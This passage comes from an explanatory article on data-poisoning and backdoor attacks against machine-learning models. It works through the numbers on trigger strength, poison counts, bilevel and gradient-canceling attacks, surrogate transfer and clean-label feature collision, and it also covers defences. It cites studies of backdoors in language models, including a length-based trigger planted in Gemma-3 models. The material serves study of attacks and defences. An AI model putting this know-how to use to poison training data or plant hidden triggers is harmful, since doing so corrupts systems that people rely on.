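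The poisoned share of the data also matters if clean data contain the trigger. Suppose $k$ clean applications contain the trigger code and have the label "refused". With the original summed loss, the break-even condition becomes $(m-k)/2 = 3$, so the attacker needs $k+6$ poisoned rows. If 1% of 100,000 clean rows contain the code by chance, the attacker needs 1,006. A rare trigger therefore requires far fewer poisoned rows than a common one.

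Neural networks don't satisfy such neat equations, and how a developer samples the data also matters. Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person in every pass through the data to keep the classes balanced. Adding photos of other people would not have changed how often the network trained on poisoned images, but adding genuine photos of the target person would have made it train on them less often. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples matters much more than their share of the training data.

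### Stronger triggers

If the trigger sets the feature to $a$ instead of 1, its effects on the weight and on the score both grow with $a$, so the break-even number falls to $6/a^2$. At $a = 2.5$, one row is enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a proof along these lines for a different construction. On three of its datasets, including one of spam emails, the single poison sample was no further out than ordinary data.

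This assumes that the attacker can use an equally strong trigger at test time. But a sticker on a road sign is limited in size, and if the test trigger has a fixed strength, using a stronger one in training can make the attack fail. In the loan example, suppose the ten poison rows have the feature at 2 but the attacker can only set it to 1 later. A weight of 2.5 is then enough to fit the poison rows well, so training stops there, and a later application with the feature at 1 scores −0.5 and is refused. The attack succeeded with the same ten rows when the feature was at 1 in training.

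Flynn and colleagues prove that this happens in a broad class of linear models. They also trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to separate two classes of small photographs, with 5% of the data poisoned. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising. Earlier results from Chen and colleagues show a similar pattern. With 1,154 poison images and a random pixel pattern at a ratio of 10% at test time, raising the ratio used in training from 10% to 20% cut the success rate from 45% to 14%.

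Flynn and colleagues also found that a trigger of a given strength works best along the direction where clean data vary least. The dark corner pixel in BadNets is an extreme case, since it doesn't vary at all in clean images.

### Spare capacity

The loan model had a free weight that did not affect its output on any of the clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this into a general condition, which is that the model family contains a classifier that labels all the data that occur correctly and also gives the attacker's chosen labels to some set of inputs that never occur. A family's memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate such sets that it can label in every possible combination without losing any accuracy on real data.

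They prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if this capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the attacker can reach by adding a trigger, but cannot if it is zero. With a capacity of $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ different backdoors at once.

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, but the clean data vary in only 900 independent directions. The capacity is at least 100, because a trigger in any of the other 100 directions doesn't change predictions on clean data. If there are enough unused directions, the attacker doesn't have to know them, since a random direction will lie mostly outside those in which the clean data vary. But if the clean data fill the whole region of possible inputs, any change to a linear boundary misclassifies some real inputs, so the capacity is zero.

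More flexible models can have spare capacity even then. In an example from Manoj and Blum, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label changes $s$ times across that range. A model family that allows up to $d$ changes can use two of the extra changes to give a single point the wrong label, so its capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down.

In the theorem, the number of poison samples that is enough to guarantee success depends on the complexity of the model family and the success rate the attacker wants. It doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can be tiny if the dataset is large.

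Their definition of success requires that some classifier in the family fit both the clean and the poisoned data perfectly, and they assume a learner that minimises only training error. In the loan example, the model had spare capacity from the start, yet three poison rows failed. Spare capacity determines whether a backdoor can fit into the model, and the penalty determines how much poison it takes. An image network probably has plenty of spare capacity, since real photographs are a very small part of all possible arrangements of pixels.

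### Learned features and frozen ones

A linear model can only respond to a trigger through its existing features, while a neural network can learn a new feature for it, as the backdoor filters in BadNets showed. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how much this helps the attacker by comparing a linear model with a single neuron that also has a squared term. They use simulated data where the trigger shifts the poisoned inputs by an amount $\alpha$.

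In the linear model, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger in proportion to $\pi\alpha$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the class the attacker takes examples from. A triggered input moves in that direction by $\alpha$, so the total effect depends on $\pi\alpha^2$, the same trade-off as in the loan example. When the neuron's squared feature lines up with the trigger, the effect depends on $\pi\alpha^4$ instead. For the same effect with a hundredth of the poison, an attacker therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about three times as strong against the neuron.

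Here the share matters even without a penalty, because their clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's. The proof also assumes the neuron has learned the best possible feature for detecting the trigger. In their simulations, ordinary training produced a feature with 60% to 95% of the ideal overlap. They then trained a neural network on digits, clothing and small photographs, with either frozen or learned features. The frozen version needed a stronger trigger at every poisoning rate.

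Frozen features don't always protect a model, however. Chen and colleagues repeated their attacks on VGG-Face, freezing the first 37 layers, which had already been trained on clean faces, and training only the last layer on poisoned data. The blended sunglasses attack needed about ten times as many poison images as it had on DeepID, but the random pixel pattern needed only 11, compared with 115 on DeepID, and succeeded 99.9% of the time. The frozen layers probably already responded strongly to that pattern, which would leave the last layer very little to learn.

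### Convolutional networks and transformers

A fair comparison of architectures would use the same trigger, data, poisoning rate and training for each. None of the recent comparisons quite meets this standard. Most of them concern vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all the patches at every layer.

*IU* (2026) compares one nearly invisible trigger on several networks at the same poisoning rates. The trigger's success rate was lower on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks, but it was still 75.4% with 0.62% of the data poisoned. Among the convolutional networks, the larger ResNet-50 was easier to attack than ResNet-18. The trigger came from a convolutional network, though, so it may have suited networks of that type better.

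In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the BadNets attack failed on two vision transformers, ViT-T/16 and ViT-S/16, when the researchers poisoned 1% of the data. They raised the rate to 10% to get a stronger attack. They had fine-tuned these transformers from clean pretrained models, so the failure at 1% could be due to the pretraining rather than the architecture.

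The architecture also affects how a backdoor behaves. *APEX* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise inside backdoored DeiT transformers. The predictions first collapsed onto the attacker's target class, then partly spread out again under heavier noise, so a defence that looks for a lasting collapse is less reliable on these models. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also notes that defences that work well on convolutional networks perform much worse on vision transformers. Switching to transformers might make some attacks harder while also making successful attacks harder to detect.

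Small language models can be backdoored too. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of a text as the trigger, so there is no suspicious word to find. The attack worked across the Gemma-3 family, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. In a separate test of how many poisoned samples the attack needs, 90 samples gave an average success rate of 91%.

### What weakens a backdoor

With stronger regularisation, a model needs more poison to learn a backdoor. Doubling the penalty in the loan example doubles the break-even number from six rows to twelve. In the experiments of *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), which included logistic regression on handwritten digits, models learned a backdoor more easily when the penalty was weaker, training lasted longer or there was more poison. But the penalty also shrinks the weights that make the model accurate, so raising it too far makes the model less accurate.

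Manoj and Blum show that limiting the size of a model's weights can also expose an attack. Suppose the trigger is no larger than the margin between the classes, and the developer allows weights only as large as the clean data require. With enough poison, no permitted model can fit all the training data with that margin. The developer could tell from the poor fit that something is wrong, but not which samples are poisoned.

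Some attacks fail because there are too few poisoned examples for the model to learn the trigger. When Chen and colleagues blended large black-framed glasses into 57 training images, the attack's success rate was 7%, but with purple sunglasses in the same number of images it was above 90%. The researchers suggest the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, the success rate was above 90% for every pair of glasses they tried.

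Processing the inputs can help if it weakens the trigger. Suppose the loan company smooths its data before making a prediction, which halves the value of the trigger feature. The backdoor then fails with ten poison rows and narrowly fails with 100. If the company also smooths the training data, the model learns from the weakened trigger, and 24 rows are enough to break even. Similarly, halving the strength of the Hello Kitty cartoon at test time cut the success rate from 83% to 37% with 115 poison images, but only from 99.9% to 93% with 577. An attacker who expects the processing can respond with more poison or a stronger trigger.

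Chen and colleagues tried removing outliers by discarding the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, but this removed no poison samples. Retraining on clean data works better, but it may leave part of the backdoor in place. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 75% on ordinary signs and 62% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor scored 70% on signs with the trigger.

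More poison can also make a backdoor easier to remove. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, tested how well backdoors at different poisoning rates survive fine-tuning on a small clean set. Before fine-tuning, a network trained on 5% poisoned data classified 99% of the clean set correctly, compared with 92% for a network trained on 10%. The first network had fewer errors to correct, so fine-tuning probably changed its weights less, including those that hold the backdoor.

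## Why do some attacks need to know the model, and when do they work on another?

A backdoor attack adds a new, easily learned pattern to the training data, and the victim's model learns it during normal training. Lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs is harder, because a few poison samples have to counteract what the model learns from thousands of clean examples. The most effective poison samples depend on how the model learns, so the attacker has to know or guess the victim's learning algorithm.

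### Two nested problems

Biggio and colleagues solved two nested optimisation problems when they adjusted the pixels of a single digit to damage a support vector machine. In the inner problem, the victim chooses the parameters that best fit the poisoned data. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the poison that makes those parameters perform as badly as possible.

Let $x_p$ be the features of the poison sample and $w$ the model's parameters. $T(w, x_p)$ is the total training loss on the clean and poisoned examples. $A(w)$ is the loss on some clean validation examples, which the attacker keeps aside to measure the damage. In simplified notation, the problem that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) set out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* is

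$$\max_{x_p} A(w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_w T(w, x_p).$$

This is called bilevel optimisation. The poison affects $A$ only by changing $w^*$. In an evasion attack, the model stays fixed, so the attacker only has to see how its output changes with the input.

The attacker could try small changes to the poison and retrain the model after each one. For a 784-pixel image, finding whether to raise or lower each pixel's value would take 784 training runs at every step.

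### The gradient through training

Implicit differentiation replaces all these runs with one formula. At the minimum of the training loss, its derivative with respect to the parameters is zero:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial w}(w^*, x_p) = 0.$$

If the attacker changes $x_p$ slightly, $w^*$ has to move so that this is still true. Differentiating the equation with respect to $x_p$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial w^2}\,\frac{dw^*}{dx_p} + \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial w\,\partial x_p} = 0.$$

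Solving for $dw^*/dx_p$ and applying the chain rule to $A(w^*)$ gives the gradient that the attacker follows:

$$\frac{dA}{dx_p} = -\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial w}\left(\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial w\,\partial x_p}.$$

The factors, from left to right, are:

- how fast the damage grows when the parameters move;
- how easily the parameters move. The second derivative is the curvature of the training loss, and if the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, a small extra pull hardly shifts that minimum;
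- how much the poison sample's pull on the parameters changes when the attacker alters its features.

With many parameters, the first factor is a vector and the other two are matrices.

The average of a list of numbers is a model with one parameter, the value of $w$ that minimises $T = \tfrac12\sum_i (w-x_i)^2$. Suppose 99 clean values average 10 and the attacker adds one value of 110. The average of the 100 values is then $(990 + 110)/100 = 11$. If the attacker measures damage by $A = \tfrac12(w-10)^2$, the first factor is $11 - 10 = 1$. Each value contributes 1 to the curvature, so the curvature is 100 and the second factor is 1/100. The third factor is −1. The derivative of the average with respect to the poison value is therefore 1/100, and so is the gradient of the damage. Raising the poison value from 110 to 111 confirms this, since the average rises to 11.01.

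A penalty on large parameters reduces how much poisoned data can change the model. If the penalty is $50w^2$, the curvature rises from 100 to 200 and the derivative of the average falls to 1/200. But the estimate from the clean data also falls from 10 to about 5, which is a large error to accept for the protection.

Adding one large value to 99 others shifts the median only halfway to the next value in the list, whether the added value is 110 or a million. The derivative of the median with respect to the added value is therefore zero, so the attacker can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower that value.

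### Linear models

The formula works well for support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression, which is least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights. Their training losses are convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution, and the models usually have few enough weights for a computer to handle the matrices. Demontis and colleagues derived the gradient for logistic regression, and their attack typically converged after about a hundred steps.

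Many training examples have no effect on a support vector machine's boundary, so a poisoning attack has to keep its sample among those that do. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes an attack that starts from a mislabelled copy of an example, which must lie deep enough on the wrong side of the boundary. If the sample moves too far onto the side that matches its false label, it stops affecting the boundary and the gradient vanishes. The gradient formula also assumes that no other example enters or leaves the margin while the sample moves, so the attack takes small steps of fixed size and updates the support vector machine after each one.

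### Trees and neural networks

The formula doesn't work for decision trees because a tree, like the median, usually doesn't change when a poison sample changes slightly, so Timber searches through label flips instead.

Neural networks do have gradients, but the second factor is a problem. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its matrix of second derivatives has more than 100 trillion entries. Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. In addition, a network has many minima, so the victim's training may find a different minimum from the one the attacker analyses.

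Muñoz-González, Wongrassamee and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided the matrix by differentiating through the steps of training. Storing every intermediate set of weights would take too much memory, so they recomputed the weights by running the training in reverse. This made it possible to attack neural networks and problems with more than two classes. However, *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that the attack lowered neural networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

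Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tried to do better in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* ("indiscriminate" is another word for availability attacks). Their attack, total gradient descent ascent or TGDA, goes as follows:

1. Train the victim's model on clean data. Separately, train a second network to reproduce clean images, which will later generate the poison.
2. Give the second network some training images, and adjust its weights so that the images it produces do more damage. Their labels stay the same.
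3. Train the victim's model for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned data, then go back to step 2.
4. At the end, train a new model from scratch on the mixture and measure its accuracy.

Step 2 uses the gradient formula, but the conjugate gradient method computes the product the attacker needs without writing out the matrix. One network generates all the poison, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poison samples.

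The table shows the drop in accuracy from each attack, in percentage points, with three poison samples added for every 100 clean ones. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
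| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | too slow to run | 5.54 |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and TGDA took 75 hours. Even so, CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which TGDA reduced accuracy by more than the share of poison it added. Flipped labels barely affected the networks. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy.

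TGDA also fails if the attacker ignores the inner problem and keeps the victim's model fixed throughout the attack. The resulting poison lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.02 points. An attacker can also try to simplify the problem by maximising the same training loss that the victim minimises. That poison lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points and slightly raised the convolutional network's accuracy. A high loss on the poison doesn't mean that the model does badly on clean inputs.

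Early results on small datasets make poisoning attacks look stronger than they are on larger ones. Lu and colleagues reran the back-gradient attack and the attack on support vector machines with training sets of different sizes, always with 3% poison, and both attacks did less damage as the training set grew. Size makes no such difference when the target is a simple average, since changing 1% of the values to 110 raises an average of 10 to 11 however long the list is. The attacks probably do more damage on small training sets because a few hundred images don't determine the 784 weights of a digit classifier very well, so poison can easily shift some combinations of weights.

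### Choosing the damaged model first

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) removed the nesting in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. In their attack, called gradient canceling, the attacker first picks a bad set of parameters as the target. Lu and colleagues found these by overwriting a trained model's weights directly, which an attacker who controls only data can't do. The attacker then computes how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from the target, and adjusts the poison until its pull cancels that of the clean data. If training reaches the target, no net pull moves the model away from it.

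Whether such poison exists depends on the loss function. Take a logistic regression with a single weight, no penalty, and 100 clean examples that all have feature 1 and label "positive". Any negative weight misclassifies all of them. The attacker adds examples labelled "negative" and chooses their features. At a weight of −0.1, each clean example pulls the weight up with a strength of 0.525, and a poison sample with feature $x$ pulls it down with a strength of

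$$\frac{x}{1+e^{0.1x}}.$$

This is largest at about $x = 12.8$, where it is 2.79. Beyond that, the target model classifies the poison sample so confidently that the sample loses its influence on training. The attacker therefore needs at least $52.5/2.79$ samples, which rounds up to 19. The next table repeats the calculation for other weights and compares the results with least-squares regression, where the clean examples have the value 1 and the attacker can choose any value for the poison.

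| Target weight | Logistic regression, any feature | Logistic regression, features up to 1 | Least squares, any feature and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 2 | 102 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 19 | 111 | 1 |
| −1 | 263 | 272 | 1 |
| −10 | 3,591 | 3,591 | 1 |

In least squares, a single sample's influence on the model has no upper limit, so one poison sample with feature 10 and value −210 gives a weight of exactly −10. In logistic regression, that influence is limited. Lu and colleagues prove that for most common classifiers, an attacker needs a minimum number of poison samples to reach a given set of parameters, and this number is easy to compute without any training. Least-squares regression has no such minimum.

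The threshold applies to only one set of parameters, though. Ruining a model's accuracy may take less poison, since the attacker may find other parameters that are just as bad and easier to reach. In the table, two samples are enough to make the model misclassify everything if the features are unlimited, but it takes more than a hundred if the features must stay within the range of the clean data.

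For the damaged models that Lu and colleagues chose, the thresholds ranged from 0.98 to 2.48 poison samples per clean one. With that much poison, ResNet-18 lost 20.0 points, almost as much as the 21.7 it lost when its weights were overwritten. With three poison samples per 100 clean ones, the attack couldn't reach its targets, but it still moved the models part of the way. ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points, logistic regression about 23, the three-layer network 6.1 and the convolutional network 9.6, far more than they lost under TGDA.

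The MNIST figures come from attacks in which the poisoned images could have pixel values outside the range of real images. When the values were clipped to that range, the accuracy losses fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the convolutional network. Sever, a defence that discards the training examples with the most unusual gradients, reduced the convolutional network's loss to 4.4 points. Networks are therefore easier to poison than the results of 2017 and 2022 suggested, but all of these attacks used the victim's architecture and training data.

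### When poison transfers

An attacker who lacks these has to compute the poison against a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues asked what determines whether such poison also harms the real victim. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to the poison sample's features, and $\hat g$ the same gradient for the surrogate. If the attacker moves the sample a short distance $d$ in the direction of $\hat g$, the victim's validation loss rises by approximately

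$$\Delta A \approx d\,\|g\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\|g\|$ is the size of the victim's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\hat g$. In a white-box attack the angle is zero. At 60 degrees the poison does half as much damage, and at 90 degrees it does none.

The size of the gradient depends only on the victim. If the victim uses a median, the gradient is zero, so poison computed on an average is useless. Within one model family, strong regularisation shrinks the gradient by making the parameters harder to move. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between families. A support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

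Alignment, measured by $\cos\theta$, is a property of a pair of models, so the attacker can't compute it without the victim's model. The attacker can still make high alignment more likely by guessing the right kind of surrogate.

The formula leaves out the surrogate's variability. If training the surrogate on a different sample of similar data would change its loss a lot, the attacker may be optimizing toward a maximum of the loss that exists only in that one surrogate. Demontis and colleagues measure variability as the variance of the loss at the attack point across surrogates trained on different samples.

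### Experiments on digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas by poisoning classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained on 500 images, computed the attack using 1,000 validation images and tested on another 1,000. They added up to 125 poison samples, or 20% of the final training set, and averaged the results over 10 random data splits. The surrogates were linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, and support vector machines with curved boundaries. Each had a strongly regularised version, which they call low-complexity, and a weakly regularised one, which they call high-complexity. The victims also included random forests and neural networks.

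In the white-box tests, the high-complexity version of each model was more vulnerable than the low-complexity one, as expected from the gradient sizes. In the transfer tests, the best surrogates generally matched the victim's complexity. The exceptions were low-complexity logistic and ridge surrogates, whose poison transferred better to linear victims in general.

Alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients predicted transfer well. The closer the alignment, the more the poison resembled what a white-box attack would have produced, and the closer it came to doing the same damage. Some transferred poison did more damage than the white-box attack. This can happen because a gradient method finds only a local maximum, and a smoother surrogate can lead it to a higher one.

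The surrogate's variability mattered much less in poisoning than in evasion, where stable, low-complexity surrogates transferred best. Among support vector machines, the more variable surrogates did better at poisoning. A simple surrogate therefore suits evasion, but a poisoning attacker benefits from finding out how strongly the victim regularises its model and matching that in the surrogate.

Random forests resisted the transferred poison quite well, and so did neural networks when the poison came from low-complexity linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit the odd-looking poison samples without changing their predictions for other images. Poison made against low-complexity models was visibly distorted, which would make it easier to isolate. But they built none of the poison for forests or networks, and they knew of no attack on forests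 at the time. Timber, a later attack that uses the structure of forests, seriously damaged small ones. The forests therefore resisted the transferred poison partly because it wasn't designed for them.

The second experiment used photographs of six famous people, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing. The task was to recognise the person with the most pictures. The main findings were the same as before. High-complexity models were again more vulnerable to white-box attacks, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for logistic regression. High- and low-complexity surrogates didn't differ significantly in any of the four model families, which Demontis and colleagues attributed to the small training sets.

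In 2022, Lu and colleagues used TGDA on all ten MNIST digits to test whether poison made for one neural network also works on another. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with three poison samples per 100 clean ones.

| Poison built against | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
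| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison built against the convolutional network worked on all three models, and it harmed logistic regression more than the white-box attack did. Poison built against the other models lost three-quarters or more of its effect on the convolutional network. These results don't fit the rule about matching the surrogate's complexity to the victim's very well, though that rule came from comparing versions of simpler models on a two-class task. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim would do best here with the convolutional surrogate, but it is also by far the slowest to attack.

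### Datasets that protect a linear model

Even a white-box attack can fail because of the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the best attacks on linear models with 3% poison. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the results varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the results for a linear support vector machine under the most damaging of the four attacks. The last column is the distance between the averages of the two classes, divided by the width of the range in which the attacker may place poison, both measured along the direction the clean model uses to separate the classes.

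| Dataset | Error without poison | Rise in error, in points | Class distance / allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam and ordinary email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 0.01 |

In the email data, the attacker can place poisoned points about a hundred times as far out as the distance between the classes. Low error on clean data does not protect a model. After Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, the clean error was 0.2%, but the attack still raised the error by 33.1 percentage points. On the census data, the clean error is high, but the attack adds little to it.

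These results could mean that nobody has found the right attack on the digits, so Suya and colleagues looked for a limit that holds for every attack. Their argument is short for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. An example has zero hinge loss if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1. Its loss is 1 on the boundary and grows steadily on the wrong side.

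1. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error rate can't exceed its average loss on clean data.
2. The victim picks the model with the lowest total loss on the mixed data. The clean model was also available, so the poisoned model's total loss is no higher than the clean model's would be on the same data.
3. If the boundary runs through the region where poison is allowed, and scores in that region span a range $s$, the clean model's loss on any poison sample is at most $1+s$.

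With $\epsilon$ poison samples per clean example, and leaving out the penalty on the weights, this gives

$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + \epsilon\,(1+s).$$

Suppose the clean loss is 0.05 and the attacker adds 3% poison. If $s = 4$, the error can't exceed $0.05 + 0.03 \times 5 = 20\%$, whatever the attacker does. If $s = 40$, the bound is 128%, which is no guarantee because the error can't exceed 100% anyway.

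Suya and colleagues derived the best possible attack exactly for a simplified model with one feature and two bell-shaped classes of equal width. The attacker puts all the poison at the two ends of the allowed range and gives each point the label of the farther class. This shifts the boundary or, if the range is wide enough, reverses the classifier. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the classifier's error is 2.3% without poison and 97.7% when reversed. Moving the classes further apart makes a reversal more damaging but harder to achieve.

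These results suggest defending models by limiting where poison can lie. Suya and colleagues tried this on the Enron emails with a filter that discards training examples far from the class averages. The error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%, although the filter raised the ratio in the last column from 0.01 to 0.11. They note that the ratio correlates with vulnerability but may not cause it. The resistance of some digit pairs also doesn't extend to classifying all ten digits, where gradient canceling with clipped pixels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 11 points.

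Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the number of poison samples that a training set of $N$ examples can withstand in a targeted attack is proportional to $N/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner would need to get the target right. Suya and colleagues note that $n$ is usually unknown, but the conjecture implies that some targets within a dataset are much easier to attack than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They ran 900 white-box attacks on photographs of planes from CIFAR-10, eight times each, poisoning 1% of the training data with gradient matching, which hides poison in ordinary-looking images. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

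A defender can predict much of an image's vulnerability to poisoning without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each one classified an image correctly during training. Images the models kept getting wrong were the easiest to poison, with an average success rate of 94%. For images the models almost always got right, the rate was as low as 47% for some of the attacker's chosen classes. Xu and colleagues also computed the gradient canceling threshold for each image, to estimate how much poison it would take to make a model assign a particular wrong label.

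### From needing only the data to needing the algorithm

Random label flips require the attacker to know the least, optimised poison requires the most, and attacks that use surrogate models fall in between. This order roughly follows the levels of knowledge that Lu and colleagues distinguish.

| What the attacker needs to know | Attacks | When they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inputs or the model | Random label flips | When the model averages out scattered errors, as forests and networks do |
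| Something about the inputs, but not the model | Dictionary emails, a false copy of the target row, a backdoor with a rare trigger | When the model can't fit the poison separately from the clean data |
| Similar data, and a good guess at the model family and its regularisation | Optimised poison built on a surrogate | When the surrogate's gradients point in a different direction from the victim's |
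| The training data, the algorithm and its settings | TGDA, gradient canceling, Timber | When the data or the limits on feature values leave little room for damage |

An attacker could also know the test data, which Lu and colleagues treat as a further level of knowledge. Cinà and colleagues note that some attacks can't work without it, because poison built for one test input isn't expected to affect others. The false copy of a row is one such attack.

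Knowing more about the model doesn't always let an attacker do more damage. One false copy made a random forest give the wrong answer almost every time, while 125 samples optimised on other models barely lowered a forest's overall accuracy. The attacks lower in the table are useful when simpler ones can't achieve the attacker's goal, such as lowering a network's accuracy on all inputs.

In a 2021 benchmark, targeted attacks became much less effective when the attacker had to rely on a surrogate model in place of the victim's. Xu and colleagues therefore gave their attacker full knowledge of the victim's architecture and training scheme. Their 2026 success rates describe the strongest case, so an attacker without access to the model should expect lower ones.

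## How is poison hidden in images?

Xu and colleagues ran an attack called gradient matching on photographs of planes. It leaves every label correct and changes each training image so little that a person checking the dataset would probably accept it. Such attacks suit images because an image consists of thousands of numbers, each of which can change slightly without anyone noticing.

### Small changes to many pixels

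A colour image stores three brightness values for each pixel, from 0 to 255. Researchers usually limit the attacker by setting a bound $\varepsilon$ on the change to any one value:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Software often rescales brightness to between 0 and 1, so papers write the bound as a fraction. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a brightness of 100 on the original 0 to 255 scale can become anything from 92 to 108.

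A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose a feature inside a network is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. If an attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, and lowers all the others by the same amount, the sum rises by $3{,}072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$. Random noise of the same size typically changes the sum by only about 1.7, because most of the changes cancel out. Both look like faint noise to a viewer, but the attacker's pattern moves the feature about 55 times as far. An attacker can't do the same to the words of an email, because a word can't be changed by 3%.

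### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who knows the victim's network but not its training data. The attacker wants the network to classify one particular fish, the target $t$, as a dog. They start from a real photograph of a dog, the base $b$, and look for a poison image that resembles the dog but has nearly the same embedding as the fish:

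$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2.$$

Here $f$ gives the network's embedding of an image, and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the base. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that moves the poison's embedding towards the fish's and a step that moves its pixels back towards the dog. A human labels the result "dog". The network then learns to assign the label "dog" to a point right next to the fish in embedding space, and usually gives the fish the same label.

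Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a pretrained network. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus one poison image. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, and the attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Accuracy on clean test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. A version that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of the full range also succeeded every time.

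The attack had a perfect success rate partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that such a success rate isn't generally possible.

The attack also depends on $f$ staying the same. In one test, the embedding of a poison frog image matched that of a target airplane until all the layers of a small network were retrained with the poison. Retraining changed the early layers, which moved the poison's embedding back among the frogs and left the airplane's among the airplanes. The match had exploited a flaw in the network's features, and training on the correctly labelled poison image repaired it.

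To keep the poison images and the target together during training, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into 50 different base images at 30% opacity before optimising them. This raised the success rate to about 60% in attacks meant to make the network mistake a bird for a dog. But blending at 30% can change a pixel value by up to 76 levels, more than nine times the 8 levels allowed by a bound of 8/255.

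### Surrounding the target

Feature collision requires a frozen $f$, and the attacker must craft the poison with the same $f$ that the victim uses. Two networks trained on the same photographs have different embedding spaces, so images that collide in one may be far apart in the other. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) reduces the need for a matching $f$ by surrounding the target with several poison images in embedding space.

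Suppose the last layer gives an embedding $z$ the score $s(z) = w \cdot z + a$, and a positive score means "ship". If the target's embedding is a weighted average of the poison embeddings, $z_t = \sum_j c_j z_j$, where the weights $c_j$ are non-negative and add up to 1, then

$$s(z_t) = \sum_j c_j\, s(z_j).$$

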